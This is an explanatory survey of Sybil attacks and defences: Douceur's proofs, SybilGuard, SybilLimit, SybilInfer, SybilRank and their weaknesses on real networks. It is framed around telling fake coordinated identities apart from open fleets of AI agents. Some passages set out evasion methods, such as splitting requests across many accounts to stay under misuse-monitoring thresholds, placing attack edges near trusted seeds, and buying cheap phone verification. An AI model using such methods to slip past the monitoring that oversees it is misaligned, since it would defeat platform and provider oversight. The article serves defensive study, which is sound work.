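# Telling coordinated fake agent identities apart from legitimate fleets of AI agents

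## The Sybil attack and the 2002 proof that identities cannot be counted for free

In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many identities and passes them off as separate parties. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested it, and John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) made it the standard term. The attack threatens any system that relies on counting separate participants, such as an online vote, a seller's rating, a free allowance per user, or a network that stores each file on several supposedly unrelated machines. Early work on the problem assumed that each honest participant would use only one identity. That assumption is less reliable now that companies and individuals openly run hundreds of AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks in many steps).

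In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced a search of 968 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that Russian actors ran with purpose-built software. A deputy editor-in-chief at the state broadcaster RT organised the software's development, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the group that had access to it. Many of the accounts posed as Americans. One supposed resident of Minneapolis posted a video of President Putin talking about the borders of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania. The operators managed the accounts through a control panel. According to an advisory from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, the panel had one tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the automated actions to run on their behalf.

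A legitimate fleet of AI agents carried out the search through DNA data described in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search involved 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, all from one research brief. Some agents reviewed the work of others and opened new tasks as they went.

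Without the names, the two records would look much alike. Each has close to a thousand identities that run on the same software and get their work from a single source. If anything, the honest fleet would look more suspicious, because Anthropic had no reason to disguise anything. The Russian software gave each persona a proxy address (an internet address that hides the real one) to match its supposed home, according to Help Net Security's *How AI-powered software spreads Russian disinformation on X*.

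A few terms need fixing before going further. An *operator* is the person or organisation that runs one or more accounts or agents. A *Sybil identity* is one of several identities that a single operator presents as if they belonged to different parties. A *legitimate fleet* is a set of many similar agents whose operators do not pretend that the agents are independent parties. The pretence carries the whole distinction, and formal work often leaves it out. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), a paper on markets in which traders bid for bundles of goods, uses a map π from each identity to the "principal", the real economic actor who owns it. An identity i is then a Sybil whenever some other identity has the same owner:

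i is a Sybil ⇔ there is a j ≠ i with π(i) = π(j)

That definition makes sense for a market whose rules treat every bidder as a separate trader, but under it all 949 agents in Anthropic's search would be Sybils.

A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are Sybil identities. When Sybil identities are rare, a detector can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are Sybil identities, and a detector catches 900 of those while flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 9,990 innocent accounts, so its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8 per cent. Legitimate fleets lower precision in a different way, because they are innocent accounts with exactly the traits the detector looks for. If one platform hosted both the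 968 Russian accounts and the 949 agents, a rule that flagged all of them and nobody else would have a precision of only 968 / 1,917, or about 50 per cent.

### Automation, common control and harm

Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating three independent questions as one: whether software controls an account, whether several accounts share an operator, and whether that operator is doing harm.

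| Case | Automated? | Shared operator? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Russian accounts on X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's search agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| One person typing fake reviews under fifty names | No | Yes | Yes |
| A shopper's single AI assistant | Yes | No | No |
| A fraudster with one account | No | No | Yes |

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) abandons web security's long-standing use of automation as a proxy for harm. The company, which filters traffic for website owners, observes that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", and that a site needs to know whether it can support a visitor's behaviour. Even classifying a visitor as automated or human has become difficult. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore give the example of a shopper who browses an online store themselves and then hands the checkout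 to an assistant in the same session.

Similarity is equally poor evidence of common control. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which deals with AI agents that report evidence, points out that identical reports can come from independent observations, while reports that look very different can be reworkings of a single observation. The paper includes a theorem that no method can tell these cases apart in general just by comparing the reports, so a method that does must also use some information about where the reports came from.

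So, strictly speaking, a Sybil detector has to find both common control and concealment. Whether the operator is also doing harm is a separate question that depends on what the accounts do, and many kinds of harm need only one account.

### What a wrong count costs

Votes and ratings are the oldest target of Sybil attacks. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) describes a recommender system in which no more than about 1 per cent of users vote on any given item. With 100,000 users, an item draws at most 1,000 honest votes, so an attacker with 1,001 accounts can outvote them all. Some systems fail with far fewer fake identities. Tor, which hides who is talking to whom by passing traffic through a chain of relays, can lose that protection on a connection when one attacker controls two relays in the chain.

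Reputation systems have the same weakness. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that registers several identities and has them report good dealings with one another, creating a well-reviewed trading partner. Another agent that checks the record before a deal sees many endorsements and cannot tell that they come from one source.

One natural fix is to give newcomers very little weight. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, does this and proves that m Sybil identities add at most on the order of m · w to an attacker's influence, where w is a newcomer's starting weight. But an attacker can make m very large. If a newcomer counts for a hundredth of an established reviewer, 10,000 newcomers count for a hundred reviewers, and a script can create 10,000 agents in an afternoon.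 The paper acknowledges this and also calls for limits on the rate of new identities, registration costs per operator and detection by behaviour.

Free allowances fail as limits because an operator with m accounts gets m times the quota. *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a 2026 proposal for agent identity, lists the extreme version among its threats, in which an adversary creates many agents until they use up storage or bandwidth and shut other users out. It also stresses that each identity in a Sybil swarm may be valid on its own. If so, checking credentials one at a time would not reveal the swarm.

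Sybil attacks do less visible damage to misuse monitoring, in which a model provider, platform or website looks for harmful use across accounts and sessions. If a provider reviews any account with more than 50 suspicious requests a day, an operator with 100 accounts can send 40 from each, or 4,000 a day in total, without triggering a review. Bans are also less effective, because the operator can switch to another account with a clean history.

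A site can also mistake many people for one. People behind a company network or a privacy service can share one internet address, and a site that treats the address as one visitor will throttle them all. Cloudflare describes the usual fix, which is to guess a higher limit for shared addresses. A site that allows each visitor ten requests a second might allow a shared address a hundred. If the guess is too low, the site still blocks innocent people, but if it is too high, a single scraper gets the allowance of ten people.

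### Douceur's model

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers serve one another without a central server. Such networks guard against bad machines through redundancy, by keeping copies of a file on several machines or splitting a secret among them. This relies on the machines not all being bad at once, and it works only if they are in fact separate machines.

His model separates *entities*, the actual participants, from *identities*, the names under which they appear. An operator, as defined above, is an entity. Correct entities follow the rules, while faulty ones may do anything their resources permit. All entities connect to a shared communication cloud, which delivers each message to every other entity within a bounded time. A correct entity presents exactly one identity, but a faulty one may present a legitimate identity and any number of counterfeits.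 The problem is how a correct entity, which sees only messages, can accept the legitimate identities and reject the counterfeits.

Douceur deliberately chose a setting that favours the defender, in which messages always arrive and nobody can break the cryptography. This makes his negative results stronger, because a defence that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real network. He does exclude direct physical links between machines, arguing that a dedicated wire to a remote machine is already a form of centrally supplied identification.

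Douceur suggests using a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a public key as a form of identity, which nobody else can forge and which persists from one message to the next. A valid signature therefore shows that today's message comes from the holder of yesterday's key. It doesn't show whether two different keys have different holders, and making another key takes almost no effort.

That leaves the local entity with three sources of information: a trusted agency, its own tests, and reports from other entities. Douceur sets the agency aside and shows the problems with the other two in four lemmas, each with a proof of a few lines.

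### Tests of resources

Two unfamiliar identities can prove directly that they belong to different entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone. Douceur describes three such tasks. The local entity, which does the checking, can broadcast a request and accept only the replies that arrive within a short interval, which strains an impostor's bandwidth. It can give each identity a large block of random data to store and later ask for excerpts. Or it can set each identity a computational puzzle: given a random value y, find x and z such that the hash of x, y and z concatenated ends in n zero bits. The solver has no faster method than trying candidates one after another. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, but checking an answer always takes a single hash.

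Lemma 1 puts a floor under the damage. Let r be the resources of the weakest participant that the system wants to admit, and R the resources of the attacker. The attacker can present

g = ⌊R / r⌋

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. The proof is almost a restatement. If g of the weakest participants can pass with g identities, then g · r resources are enough to pass g times, and the attacker has at least that much. An operator with ten times the minimum therefore gets ten identities. Cleverer puzzles do not change this, because any test that the weakest honest machine can pass is a test that a machine ten times as strong can pass ten times.

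Ten identities might be tolerable, but Lemma 2 shows that a single attacker can present any number of them if the local entity does not test all identities at the same time. The attacker's bandwidth and processor time become available again as soon as a test ends. If the puzzle takes one minute, an operator with ten times the minimum resources can pass ten tests every minute and hold 14,400 identities after a day. Even an attacker with only the minimum resources can reach 1,440.

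Storage is the exception because a disk full of someone else's random data stays full. The local entity can keep asking for new excerpts and remove any identity that fails to answer, so the operator stays at ten identities permanently. The serious drawback is that the test works only if it takes up most of every participant's disk, including those of honest participants. Douceur notes that the data could be something the network wants to keep anyway, in encrypted form.

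### Identities that vouch for one another

Testing everyone in person is slow, so a local entity might also accept an identity once q already accepted identities vouch for it. Lemma 3 concerns a set F of faulty entities, |F| in number, with combined resources R_F. They can obtain an unlimited number of identities if either of these holds:

|F| ≥ q  or  R_F ≥ (q + |F|) · r

The conspirators need q accepted identities between them. They can get that many if there are at least q of them, or if they have enough resources to create the rest under Lemma 1. Those q identities can then vouch for any number of others. The extra |F| in the formula allows for rounding, since each conspirator may have a leftover fraction of r that is too small for another identity. For the lone operator with ten times the minimum resources, the inequality is 10 ≥ q + 1, so a rule requiring nine vouchers doesn't stop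 the attack. A rule requiring ten doesn't stop it either, because ten is a whole number and leaves no fraction unused.

The obvious reply is to raise q. Lemma 4 shows the limit of that. Suppose the correct entities, |C| in number, test newcomers at different times. Then even a faulty entity with the bare minimum of resources can present

g = ⌊|C| / q⌋

identities. It divides the correct entities into groups of at least q and shows each group a different face, one group at a time, with the same resources each time. Every face collects its q vouchers. With 1,000 correct entities and q = 50, that makes 20 identities. The operator with ten times the minimum can show ten faces to each group and ends up with 200. Those 200 exceed the 50 vouchers that the rule demands, so Lemma 3's mechanism takes over and the number has no ceiling. A threshold that looked five times too high for this operator falls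 to bad timing alone.

Honest machines can all test a newcomer at once if the test is a puzzle. In Douceur's method, the newcomer strings together the puzzles from all its challengers and solves one combined puzzle that answers each of them. A cheat might try to use one solution for several of its identities in the same way, but a challenger can catch this by checking whether two supposedly separate newcomers have submitted the same string. The method doesn't work for storage tests, because a disk block that holds one challenger's random data cannot also hold another's.

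The multiplication of identities feeds straight into whatever the system was protecting. A system that survives when a fraction φ of identities is faulty can rely on surviving only when φ / g of the entities are. Take a network that tolerates one third, and attackers with ten identities each: the safe share of attackers drops to one in thirty. (That is a cautious bound. Exact counting gives one in twenty-one, since one attacker with ten identities among twenty honest participants holds a third of the thirty.)

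Douceur concludes that self-reliant validation needs three things at once: participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous testing by everyone across the whole system, and a required number of vouchers greater than the number of failures in the system. He held that these conditions can be neither justifiably assumed nor achieved in a large distributed system. Nothing since has made nearly equal resources more plausible, as a data centre has far more than ten times the resources of a phone.

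### A central authority, or a cost that lasts

The proof does not apply to systems in which a trusted party vouches for one identity per entity. Where an identity ties up resources for as long as it exists, as in the storage test, the attack is still possible, but the attacker can hold at most R / r identities.

With certificates, an agency checks each applicant against some outside record and signs a credential. Mohaisen and Kim regard this as potentially the only method that can eliminate the attack outright, but they note that the agency needs something reliable to check against, which is hard to get in many settings. A related idea puts the credential in a tamper-resistant device that costs enough to discourage bulk buying, though this helps little where two identities are enough to do the damage.

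Many systems rely implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is CFS, a cooperative storage system that identified each machine partly by a hash of its IP address. Its security therefore depended on ICANN, which oversees the allocation of IP addresses. A privacy feature proposed for IPv6 would have removed much of that security, even though the feature had nothing to do with CFS.

Phone verification today relies in the same way on an unacknowledged authority, the mobile carriers, and there is a market for getting past it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what vendors charged to verify a fake account by text message in the year to July 2025. The average price was 8 cents in Russia, 10 cents in the UK, 26 cents in the US and 4.93 dollars in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. For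 X, the worldwide average was about 10 cents, so 968 accounts would cost about 97 dollars. Reliability varies by vendor. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's over 90 per cent.

Defenses that require resources for each identity have mostly required them only once, when the identity joins, so Lemma 2 applies. Mohaisen and Kim point out that computational puzzles have a further weakness, because an attacker with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) can solve them with other people's processor time. A botnet also defeats tests that look for many identities in one region of the network, because its machines are spread across the network. CAPTCHAs, the picture and text puzzles meant for people, require human attention instead. Attackers responded by showing the puzzles to visitors on their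 own sites, who solved them to get access to what the sites offered.

Fees are the most candid form of the idea, and they turn the question from whether an attack is possible into whether it pays. Margolin and Levine's *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* (2008) gives each application and attacker's goal a critical value k. With V the worth of the goal and c the cost of an identity, an attack is worthwhile only when

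V / c > k

In the simplest case, k is the number of identities the goal requires. In the earlier example of an item that 1,001 fake votes can swing, if a seller stands to gain 500 dollars and each account costs a one-time 10 cents, the attack costs about 100 dollars and is profitable. Margolin and Levine propose a recurring fee. If each account costs 10 cents a month and the votes must stand for a year, the attack costs about 1,200 dollars, which is more than the seller would gain, while an honest voter pays 1.20 dollars.

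An honest firm with 949 agents would pay about 1,140 dollars, the same as the attacker. Every resource test from Lemma 1 onwards also treats the two alike, because it separates operators only by their resources. A firm that can pay for a day's work by 949 agents can also pay for 949 puzzles, and so could a Russian operation funded by the Kremlin. A price high enough to stop that operation would be far too high for a student with one agent.

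Later work pursues both ways around the result. One approach tries to make vouching hard to fake by looking at each account's place in the friendship graph. Another proposes personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a distinct person without showing which one. Neither was designed for agents, which have no body to tie a credential to and can be copied with almost no resources. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of agents on blockchains, lists as an open problem how to stop one operator from spawning many agents that pass as independent, and finds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct.

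The 2002 model also has a gap that no credential fills by itself. It assumes that each correct entity presents one identity, so extra identities prove a fault, and the defender only has to count correctly. For the search through the DNA data, a perfect count would only confirm what Anthropic announced, that one operator ran 949 agents.

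## 2006 to 2012: finding fakes by their place in the friendship graph

Douceur's third lemma works because accepted identities can vouch for others freely. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) tried to limit vouching by tying it to friendships between people. An operator can register thousands of accounts, but befriending an honest person takes effort, and that person can refuse. Only a few friendships should therefore connect the operator's accounts to everyone else, however many accounts there are. Every method in this section relies on that assumption, which later proved false on several real networks.

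In the *graph* of a social network, each account is a node and each friendship is an edge between two nodes. A node's *degree* is its number of edges. The Sybil identities and the edges among them form the Sybil region, and the honest accounts form the honest region. The operator can create any edges within the Sybil region because it controls both ends. An *attack edge* joins a Sybil identity to an honest account, and the operator can increase the number of attack edges, g, only by persuading honest users to accept friendships.

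In SybilGuard, two users become friends in the graph only by exchanging a secret key outside the system, for example by phone. The edge between them means that each trusts the other not to launch a Sybil attack. If Malory talks Alice into exchanging a key and then creates a thousand more identities, Alice still holds only one key for Malory, so anything those identities send her arrives over the same edge.

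### Small cuts and short walks

If 10,000 Sybil identities connect to honest accounts through only ten attack edges, removing those ten friendships cuts off all 10,000. Removing ten friendships among honest people should rarely cut off more than a few accounts. A defender could therefore search the graph for the cut with the fewest edges per account cut off. That search is NP-hard, so finding an exact answer is impractical on a large network. Even an exact answer wouldn't show which side of the cut is fake, because an operator can copy the shape of the honest region exactly. Each method therefore starts from at least one account that the defender already knows to be honest.

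Random walks avoid the search, and *SoK*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, later worked out the connection in detail. A random walk starts at a node and repeatedly follows a random edge from its current node to the next. Early on, its position depends heavily on where it began. After enough steps, the chance of finding it at a given node settles at a value proportional to that node's degree. The *mixing time* is the number of steps until the walk's position barely depends on its starting point. A network of n nodes is "fast mixing" if its mixing time grows only as fast as log n.

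A Sybil region slows the mixing of the whole graph, because a walk that starts among honest accounts needs a long time to stumble on one of the few attack edges. There is thus a useful range of lengths in which a walk has already spread over the honest region but has probably not left it. For a walk of w steps from a randomly chosen honest node,

P(the walk crosses an attack edge) ≤ g · w / n

where n now counts the honest nodes. Each step adds at most g / n to the risk. With a million honest accounts, 1,000 attack edges and ten steps, the risk is at most 1 per cent.

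This is an average, and accounts next to the attack edges do worse. If nine of a person's ten friends are Sybil identities, a walk from that person's account will nearly always end among the fakes, and no method of this kind can protect that person.

### SybilGuard and the square root of n

SybilGuard has no central server. Each honest node, acting as a verifier, decides for itself whether to accept another node, the suspect. To do this, SybilGuard uses a modified random walk that Yu and colleagues call a random route. Every node sets up a fixed, random, one-to-one pairing of its incoming and outgoing edges. For example, a route that arrives over edge 1 might always leave over edge 3. Two routes that cross the same edge in the same direction therefore follow the same path from then on. Because the pairing is one-to-one, a route can also be traced backwards along only one possible path.

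Each node sends out a route of fixed length and registers its public key with every node along the way. The verifier accepts a suspect if their routes meet and the node at the meeting point confirms that it holds the suspect's key. (In the full protocol a node sends one route along each of its edges and takes a majority vote, which guards against the odd route that strays into the Sybil region.)

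Routes need to be long enough for two honest ones to meet. By the birthday paradox, two sets of random picks from n nodes will probably overlap once each has around √n picks. The steps of a walk are not independent picks, because each node is a neighbour of the last. A walk in a fast-mixing network needs about log n steps for each new random pick, so the route length must be on the order of √n · log n. In a simulated network of a million nodes, 95 per cent of pairs met within 1,906 steps. In a network of 10,000 nodes, 197 steps were enough.

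The same length also limits how many Sybil identities get in. All routes from the Sybil region have to enter the honest region over an attack edge, and those that use the same edge merge there. After that, they can differ only in how many steps they have left, which depends on the step at which they crossed. A route of w steps can cross at any one of them, so each attack edge allows at most w versions, and each version can register one key. Since w is on the order of √n · log n, so is the maximum number of accepted Sybil identities per attack edge.

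In the million-node network, that means befriending one honest person allows an attacker up to 1,906 accounts. The operators of the 968 Russian accounts on X would have needed to befriend only one honest person.

Yu and colleagues simulated up to 2,500 attack edges, or about 100 attackers with 25 honest friends each. Even then, 99.8 per cent of honest nodes kept a majority of their routes inside the honest region, so the guarantee held for them. But the guarantee is weak, because at 2,500 attack edges it permits up to 2,500 × 1,906, or about 4.8 million, Sybil identities in a network of a million honest people. Roughly 525 attack edges are enough for the permitted Sybil identities to match the number of honest people.

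### SybilLimit and the logarithm

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the one long route with many short ones. Each node sends out r routes, where r is a fixed multiple of √m and m is the number of edges in the honest region. Each route has only about log n steps and runs in a separate round with its own random pairings. The node registers its key only on the last edge of each route, the "tail". A verifier accepts a suspect if the two share a tail and the suspect's key is registered there.

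The switch from nodes to edges matters because a long walk visits nodes with more connections more often, but each edge is equally likely to be the last one crossed, whatever the shape of the graph. The birthday argument then applies directly, and about √m tails on each side are enough for two honest nodes to match.

To see how many Sybil identities get in, take one attack edge and routes of w steps. As before, the operator can push at most w different routes across the edge in each round, which gives it r · w tails over all rounds. The verifier has r tails of its own, each falling at random on one of 2m possibilities (every edge counts once in each direction). The expected number of matches is at most

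r · (r · w) / 2m

Since r² is a fixed multiple of m, the two cancel and leave a constant times w. The operator does best by registering a different identity on every tail, and even then the accepted identities cannot outnumber the matches. The bound per attack edge is therefore on the order of log n.

A few of the verifier's own routes will still enter the Sybil region, where the operator can invent matches for as many identities as it likes. SybilLimit therefore has the verifier count the suspects it has accepted through each tail and reject a new one if accepting it would push that count too far above the average. The experiments usually set the limit at four times the average. A small fraction of bad tails can then admit only a small number of fakes, again on the order of log n per attack edge.

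Routes of ten steps were long enough on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal, with around 900,000 accounts each, and each attack edge let in about ten Sybil identities. Each edge let in about 20 on a network of co-authors from the DBLP bibliography, which mixes more slowly. At ten identities per edge, an operator needs about 97 friendships with honest users to get 968 accounts accepted, and nearly 100,000 to match a million honest users. Yu and colleagues took these results as the first evidence that real social networks mix fast, but they had first removed accounts with fewer than five friends, a step critics later disputed.

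They also proved that better engineering cannot improve the result much. If an operator attaches a small, fixed number of Sybil identities to each attack edge, the mixing time stays on the order of log n, and the graph still looks like that of a slightly larger honest network. Any method that relies on mixing time alone must accept those identities, so an operator with many real friends can get many fake accounts through. For the same reason, a person with two or three assistants attached to their own account would attract no attention.

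### SybilInfer and the trouble with a suspicious region

SybilGuard and SybilLimit give a yes-or-no answer for each account, while *SybilInfer* (Danezis and Mittal, 2009) estimates the probability that it is fake. *SybilInfer* assumes that the defender can see the whole graph and knows one honest node. It runs several short random walks from every node and records only where each one starts and ends. It sets the chance of following each edge so that a walk is equally likely to end at any node if the network has no bottleneck.

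Now take any set X of accounts that might be the honest ones. If X contains half the network and there is no bottleneck, about half the walks that start in X should end in X. If 95 per cent of them do, something is holding them in. SybilInfer turns these counts into the probability of the observed walks T under the assumption that X is the honest set, and then applies Bayes' theorem:

P(X is honest | T) ∝ P(T | X is honest) · P(X is honest)

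A network of n accounts has 2ⁿ possible sets of honest accounts, too many to check. The method therefore samples them with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which adds or removes one account at a time and visits probable sets more often. An account that belongs to 18 of 20 sampled sets gets a 0.9 probability of being honest.

Danezis and Mittal tested SybilInfer on artificial networks of 1,000 nodes in which an attacker had taken over 100. The attacker could add about 100 Sybil identities without detection. If it added more, SybilInfer flagged both the Sybils and the 100 compromised nodes. It wrongly flagged at most 5 per cent of honest nodes. In a comparison where the attacker had taken over 1 per cent of the nodes, malicious identities made up less than 5 per cent of those SybilInfer accepted and over 30 per cent of those SybilLimit accepted.

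Unlike the other two systems, SybilInfer has no proved limit per attack edge. In the 2011 tutorial *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, Yu objects that SybilInfer's proofs show only that Sybil identities slow the mixing, and do not bound how many accounts the method mislabels. Yu led the work on the two rival systems, but the objection is sound because an attacker looks for the worst case, which experiments can miss.

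Danezis and Mittal also ran SybilInfer on about 33,000 real LiveJournal accounts without planting an attack, and it split off a group of some 2,000. They had no way to find out who those users were. The group's thin connection to the rest of the graph could have been due to a Sybil attack, or to 6 per cent of the network's honest users happening to keep to themselves.

### SybilRank on eight accounts

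By 2012 these ideas had produced many papers but were little used in industry. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) introduced SybilRank, which ranks all accounts by suspicion instead of classifying them as honest or Sybil, because every classifier wrongly accused too many real users. A platform's staff can then review the most suspicious accounts first.

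It treats the chance that a walk lands on a node as an amount of "trust". At the start, the defender divides a fixed total of trust among a few accounts, the seeds, that staff have checked by hand. In each step every account splits its trust equally among its friends and takes in what they send. With T_i(v) for the trust of account v after i steps,

T_i(v) = Σ T_{i−1}(u) / deg(u), summed over all friends u of v

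The process stops after about log n steps. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its degree and sorts the results.

As an example, suppose there are eight accounts, A to H. A, B, C and D are all friends with one another, and so are E, F, G and H. One friendship, D–E, joins the two groups. D and E therefore have degree 4 and the others degree 3. A is the only seed and starts with trust 1. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, so the process runs for three steps.

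| | A | B | C | D | E | F, G, H (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 11/36 | 7/36 | 7/36 | 8/36 | 3/36 | 0 |
| Step 3 | 80/432 | 96/432 | 96/432 | 109/432 | 24/432 | 9/432 |
| Degree | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Step 3 ÷ degree | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

In step 1, A gives a third of its trust to each friend. In step 2, A gets back a third of what B has, a third of what C has and a quarter of what D has: 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/12 = 11/36. E receives its first trust in the same step, a quarter of D's 1/3, which is 1/12 or 3/36. In step 3, D takes in a third of the trust of A, B and C and a quarter of E's:

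11/108 + 7/108 + 7/108 + 3/144 = 109/432

E gets 24/432, a quarter of D's 8/36. F, G and H each get 9/432, a quarter of E's 3/36. After the division by degree, the lowest score in the first group is more than four times the highest in the second.

The process must stop early. If it kept running, the trust would spread until every account had the same score of 1/26, or about 0.038, because the graph's 13 edges have 26 ends in total. After three steps the second group holds 51/432 of the trust, about 12 per cent, but it would eventually hold half.

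Dividing by degree makes the ranking fairer, since an account with many friends collects more trust whoever owns it. It also removes an easy way for attackers to improve the standing of Sybil identities, which is to link them densely to each other. In simulations, this could work against EigenTrust, an older method that spreads trust in a similar way but skips the division and has walks that keep jumping back to the seeds. Under SybilRank, the extra links made the Sybil identities easier to find.

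Cao and colleagues prove that if g attack edges fall at random in a fast-mixing network, the number of Sybil identities that outrank honest accounts is on the order of g · log n. Roughly, this is because once trust has spread over the honest region, each honest account holds about one share of trust per friend, so each attack edge carries about one share into the Sybil region in each step. After log n steps, the g attack edges have carried about g · log n shares. A Sybil identity needs at least one share to score as high as an honest account, so only about g · log n of them can do so, however the operator arranges the links inside its region.

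The guarantee weakens when the attacker knows where the seeds are and befriends accounts near them. In simulations of such an attack, every method performed worse, though SybilRank declined the least. The number of attack edges also matters. In one case, 1,500 attack edges connected 5,000 Sybil identities to a 10,000-account sample of Facebook, fewer than one edge for every three Sybils. A random honest account then outranked a random Sybil identity only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

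The scores in the table would be the same whether E, F, G and H were four Sybil identities, four colleagues who had just joined because D invited one of them, or four agents that a firm runs openly and has linked to one another. SybilRank measures how well a group is connected to the seeds. It doesn't consider whether one party controls the whole group or conceals that control.

Platforms can usually also draw on the accounts they have already banned, which SybilRank ignores. Later methods based on belief propagation use both known fakes and known honest accounts. SybilBelief first gives each account a probability of being fake, which is high for known fakes, low for known honest accounts and neutral for everyone else. It then repeatedly adjusts each account's probability toward those of its friends, on the assumption that friends tend to be of the same kind. SybilSCAR makes the same assumption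 but uses a simpler update rule that scales better. If staff had already confirmed F as a fake, that label would directly raise the probabilities for E, G and H, and would have some effect on D's too. Verifying one of a firm's agents as honest would therefore help the others, but mistakenly banning one would hurt them all.

### The test on Tuenti

Tuenti was then the largest social network in Spain, with 11 million users, and people could join only by invitation. Users filed about 12,000 reports a day about abusive accounts. Tuenti's 14 reviewers worked through the reports, and only about 5 per cent of the accounts they inspected were fake.

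Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on an August 2011 snapshot of the complete friendship graph, which had 1.4 billion friendships. They first removed edges from accounts with extremely many friends, since some of those were well-maintained fakes, and excluded very recent accounts, since real newcomers also have few friends. Trust from a single seed may never reach honest people in a distant part of a network. They therefore used a standard algorithm to find communities, checked about a hundred accounts across them by hand, and used those that passed as seeds. The ranking and the community search took 20 hours of computation.

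Staff then inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and every one was fake. For the lowest million, the researchers checked 100 random accounts in each block of 50,000. All 100 were fake in the bottom block, and about 90 per cent were fake across the bottom 200,000. Above that, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50 per cent and then to about 10, because fakes that had made friends with many real users ranked among those users.

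At their usual speed, reviewers would need about 570 hours to check the bottom 200,000 accounts and would find about 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours, or 18 times as long. The estimate that 90 per cent of the bottom accounts are fake comes from inspecting 400 of them, and its margin of error is about three percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to user reports, because people report accounts for abuse, and a correct report of a real person who harasses others counts here as a miss.

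The test measures precision and gives little information about how many fakes escaped detection. The researchers estimated the total number of fakes on Tuenti but could not publish it for confidentiality reasons. They also didn't establish who ran the accounts. The 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts formed many separate clusters, which the researchers took as a sign of several unconnected attackers.

The reviewers looked for accounts with no real human behind the profile. They compared photos with stated ages, read posts and looked through lists of friends. On Tuenti in 2011, the lack of a real human was a reasonable proxy for deceit. On a network that admits AI agents, the same test would mark every agent as fake, including those whose owners had labelled them as agents.

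SybilRank's 90 per cent did not hold in every later test, even on Tuenti. Boshmaf (2016) describes a deployment there of Íntegro, a successor that first predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes. It reports that Íntegro's precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. Where the difference was that large, SybilRank's precision must have been around 10 per cent or lower, since precision cannot exceed 100 per cent.

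## 2010 to 2018: why the graph methods failed on real networks

The graph methods assume that honest accounts form a single well-connected region that short random walks can cover, and that someone running fake accounts will find it hard to befriend the people in that region. From 2010 on, researchers tested both assumptions against data from real networks, and neither held up well.

### Honest users in separate communities

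*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp, a voting scheme that limits how many votes can come from thinly connected parts of a network. Each scheme has settings that make it stricter or more lenient, and changing them added accounts to the accepted set or removed them in a consistent order. In effect, every scheme ranks accounts by how well they connect to the trusted node, and the settings only move the cutoff.

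A test on an artificial network showed what the rankings had in common. The network had two honest communities of 256 accounts each, with few links between them and a trusted node in one. The four rankings agreed closely on the top 256 accounts, which were mostly the trusted node's own community, but hardly agreed on the order within either community. All four schemes were therefore finding the community around the trusted node and treating everyone outside it as suspect. An off-the-shelf algorithm for finding communities gave comparable results.

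A second experiment began with 512 honest accounts and about 3,900 links, with no communities. The researchers rewired the links five at a time until only five joined one half of the accounts to the other, and they attached 256 Sybil identities to each version through 40 random links. As the halves drew apart, the accuracy of all four schemes fell nearly to that of a random ranking, because the Sybil identities ended up better connected to the trusted node's half than the other honest accounts were. About 20 of the 40 random links would land in that half, about four times the five links from the other honest half.

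The same pattern held in eight real networks, from Facebook links among undergraduates to coauthorship among physicists. Accuracy tended to be lower where community structure was stronger, with a correlation of −0.81. An operator who knows the network can reduce accuracy further by placing attack edges close to the trusted node. On a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, this pushed accuracy below chance, so that the schemes ranked Sybil identities above honest students.

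Viswanath and colleagues suggested giving the schemes a known account in every community, and Cao and colleagues later did this on Tuenti. This helps only communities that staff have already found and checked, so a group that joined last week would still look suspicious.

### Walks that take hundreds of steps

The SybilLimit paper had found that routes of ten steps were long enough on LiveJournal. In 2010, Mohaisen, Yun and Kim's *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* measured the same network directly and reported a mixing time of roughly 1,500 to 2,500 steps.

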